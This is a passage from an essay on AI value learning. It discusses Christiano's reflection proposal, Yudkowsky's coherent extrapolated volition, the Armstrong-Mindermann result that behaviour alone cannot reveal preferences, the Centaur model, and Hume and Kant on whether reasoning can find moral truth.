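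Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could first create a very pleasant environment and a community of copies or other people to work with. He conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer would realise their situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people.

Other commenters raised further difficulties:

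- The person might create an attractive companion, then more entertainment, and never get back to work.
- Small early choices about the environment might have large effects on the final answer.
- If people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of us.
- To bring in the rest of humanity, the person might simulate a world like Earth, with all its suffering, which a moral person might refuse to do.

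Simulating a world like Earth also wouldn't be enough to find out what the people on our Earth want. The person would need data to tell our Earth from all the others that the same physics allows. Without that data, one person's reflection replaces everyone's, and the result depends on whose brain the makers recorded.

Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome of CEV and return a single bit, yes or no. He also suggested allowing programmers at most three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. These measures could stop a bad outcome, but they provide far too little information to replace the missing facts about people.

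*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal leaves simulated humans to work out what humanity would want. It recommends identifying how humans make decisions, idealising that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to an AI. It calls the first step a problem in neuroscience and the second a conceptual problem in decision theory. A sealed AI couldn't do the neuroscience, but it might be very good at the decision theory. It could work out how to idealise any decision procedure, and people could then apply the method to themselves.

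### One choice, three explanations

The first step may need more than neuroscience. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what that person wants. Their argument works for a single choice. Aino can have tea or coffee, and she takes tea:

| Explanation | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | How she chooses |
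|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values more |
| Anti-rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the drink she values less |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

All three explanations predict that she will take tea. In general, an explanation consists of a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. If π is everything she would do in every possible situation, the data require only that

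p(R) = π.

Any reward function R fits a person's policy π if it is paired with a suitable planner p. More data will make the estimate of π more accurate, but can't separate p from R. If Aino says that she likes tea, her statement is just another action to be explained. The anti-rational explanation, in which she acts against her own preferences, can account for it by adding that she also says the opposite of what she wants.

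All three explanations predict the same result for every experiment, so a connected AI would be no better off here than a confined one with the same complete record. The bookshop case was different because an experiment could show whether advertising brought in customers, even though records couldn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the values and the rule for choosing turns the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, and this takes only a few extra bits. The explanation with no preference doesn't have to describe any values.

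The explanations that people find reasonable tend to be longer. If Aino sets an alarm for six and then switches it off, her friends will say that she wants to get up early but has trouble doing so when she's sleepy. They describe both a wish and a weakness, while an AI could predict her behaviour without separating the two. The choice of explanation can matter a great deal, because an AI that accepted the anti-rational one would bring Aino coffee for the rest of her life. If it made the same mistake about everything else, it would serve her almost as badly as possible.

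The same problem affects Yudkowsky's example of Fred and Steve. Fred hates Steve but believes that hatred doesn't justify killing. Yudkowsky treats the belief as closer to what Fred really wants. Someone else could say that Fred really wants to kill Steve and that his moral beliefs get in the way. A brain scan could show both the hatred and the belief, but not which ought to count as what he really wants.

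### Adding assumptions

People infer one another's wishes all the time, so the theorem doesn't make this impossible in practice. They can do it because they start with similar assumptions. *Normative assumptions* discusses making some of these explicit, beginning with regret. If Aino orders coffee by mistake and then says she regrets it, the AI could treat her regret as a sign of an error, which counts against explanations in which she wanted coffee.

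Regret can also be misleading. People sometimes express it out of politeness, and an AI that relied on it too heavily might try to prevent regret itself. The post suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Either method requires the further assumption that the answers or signs are reliable.

An AI supplied with human writing could learn many such assumptions, because novels, diaries and court judgments are full of people explaining what someone wanted and where they went wrong. Its makers would still have to decide that it should use those explanations as its standard. They might not need to supply much information. If the first two explanations of Aino's choice were the only candidates, a single bit would be enough to choose between them, but that bit can't come from her behaviour.

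Christiano's proposal partly avoids the problem by letting H think and accepting the answer, instead of trying to separate H's wishes from H's mistakes. But someone still has to choose the conditions H thinks under, and that choice rests on an assumption. The same person might reach different answers after a year of thinking alone and after a year of arguing with friends.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. He accepted that the AI would need a starting definition of extrapolation. He pointed out that you can't ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier without first knowing what the word means.

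### From present judgements to future ones

Predicting what people will say or choose today is much easier, because the predictor doesn't have to separate wishes from mistakes. The best-known recent example is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They trained an existing model further on over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of other participants better than models that psychologists had designed for the task.

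That is fewer than 200 choices per person, but Centaur started from Llama 3.1, which had already learned from trillions of tokens of text. The result suggests that an AI supplied with human writing may need only a modest number of experiments to predict behaviour in similar ones. It doesn't show how many a sealed AI would need without that writing. People's choices in psychology experiments are also weak evidence of what they think humanity should do with its future.

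Extrapolating people's volition takes more than predicting their judgements, as Yudkowsky's comparison of America in 1800 and 2000 shows. An abolitionist in 1800 might have been glad to learn that slavery would end, but most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. An AI that predicted their judgements perfectly would have reported their disgust. To extrapolate their volition, it would have had to work out whether they would still feel that disgust if they knew more and had thought more.

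Researchers can check a prediction about present judgements by asking people, but they can't check an extrapolation this way because nobody has yet lived through the changes that CEV describes. A partial test would be to have Talkie, whose training text stops before 1930, predict how moral opinions changed over the following decades. But wars, laws and chance also changed those opinions, so the accuracy of its predictions wouldn't settle whether it knew what people would have thought after careful reflection.

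### If reason could find moral truth

A sealed AI might avoid all of this if it could work out what is right the way it would work out a theorem. Whether it could depends partly on an old disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

According to Oxford University Press's blog (2015), followers of Hume think that beliefs should fit the world and that it is irrational to keep one that doesn't. They think desires are beyond rational criticism, and that someone whose desires don't fit the world should try to change the world. In his essay on the singularity, Chalmers infers from this view that a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. If Hume was right, a sealed AI could reason forever without finding out what to value.

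Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. One of his examples is borrowing money on a promise you know you won't keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working, so you can't consistently want everyone to follow your rule. An AI in the Game of Life could follow this argument without having met a human, because it would need only an abstract idea of agents who make agreements and rely on them.

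Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He adds that even if Kant was right about rationality, Kant may have meant a special kind that already includes morality, and an intelligent system might lack it. A sealed AI would also have trouble checking its work. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* quotes a saying that mathematics is "a game with rules but no goal" and philosophy a game with a goal but no rules. Nobody knows how to write a program that rejects bad moral arguments the way a proof checker rejects bad proofs.

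Even if a sealed AI discovered the moral truth, it wouldn't have met Sotala's request. He asked what humanity would want, and people may want things that morality neither requires nor forbids, such as a particular kind of music or a house by a lake. They might also learn the moral truth and not wish to live by all of it. Yudkowsky didn't expect any moral argument to convince every human who heard it with an open mind, but he allowed that one might, in which case CEV would include its conclusion. A sealed AI might find such an argument, but whether it would convince us depends on what humans are like.
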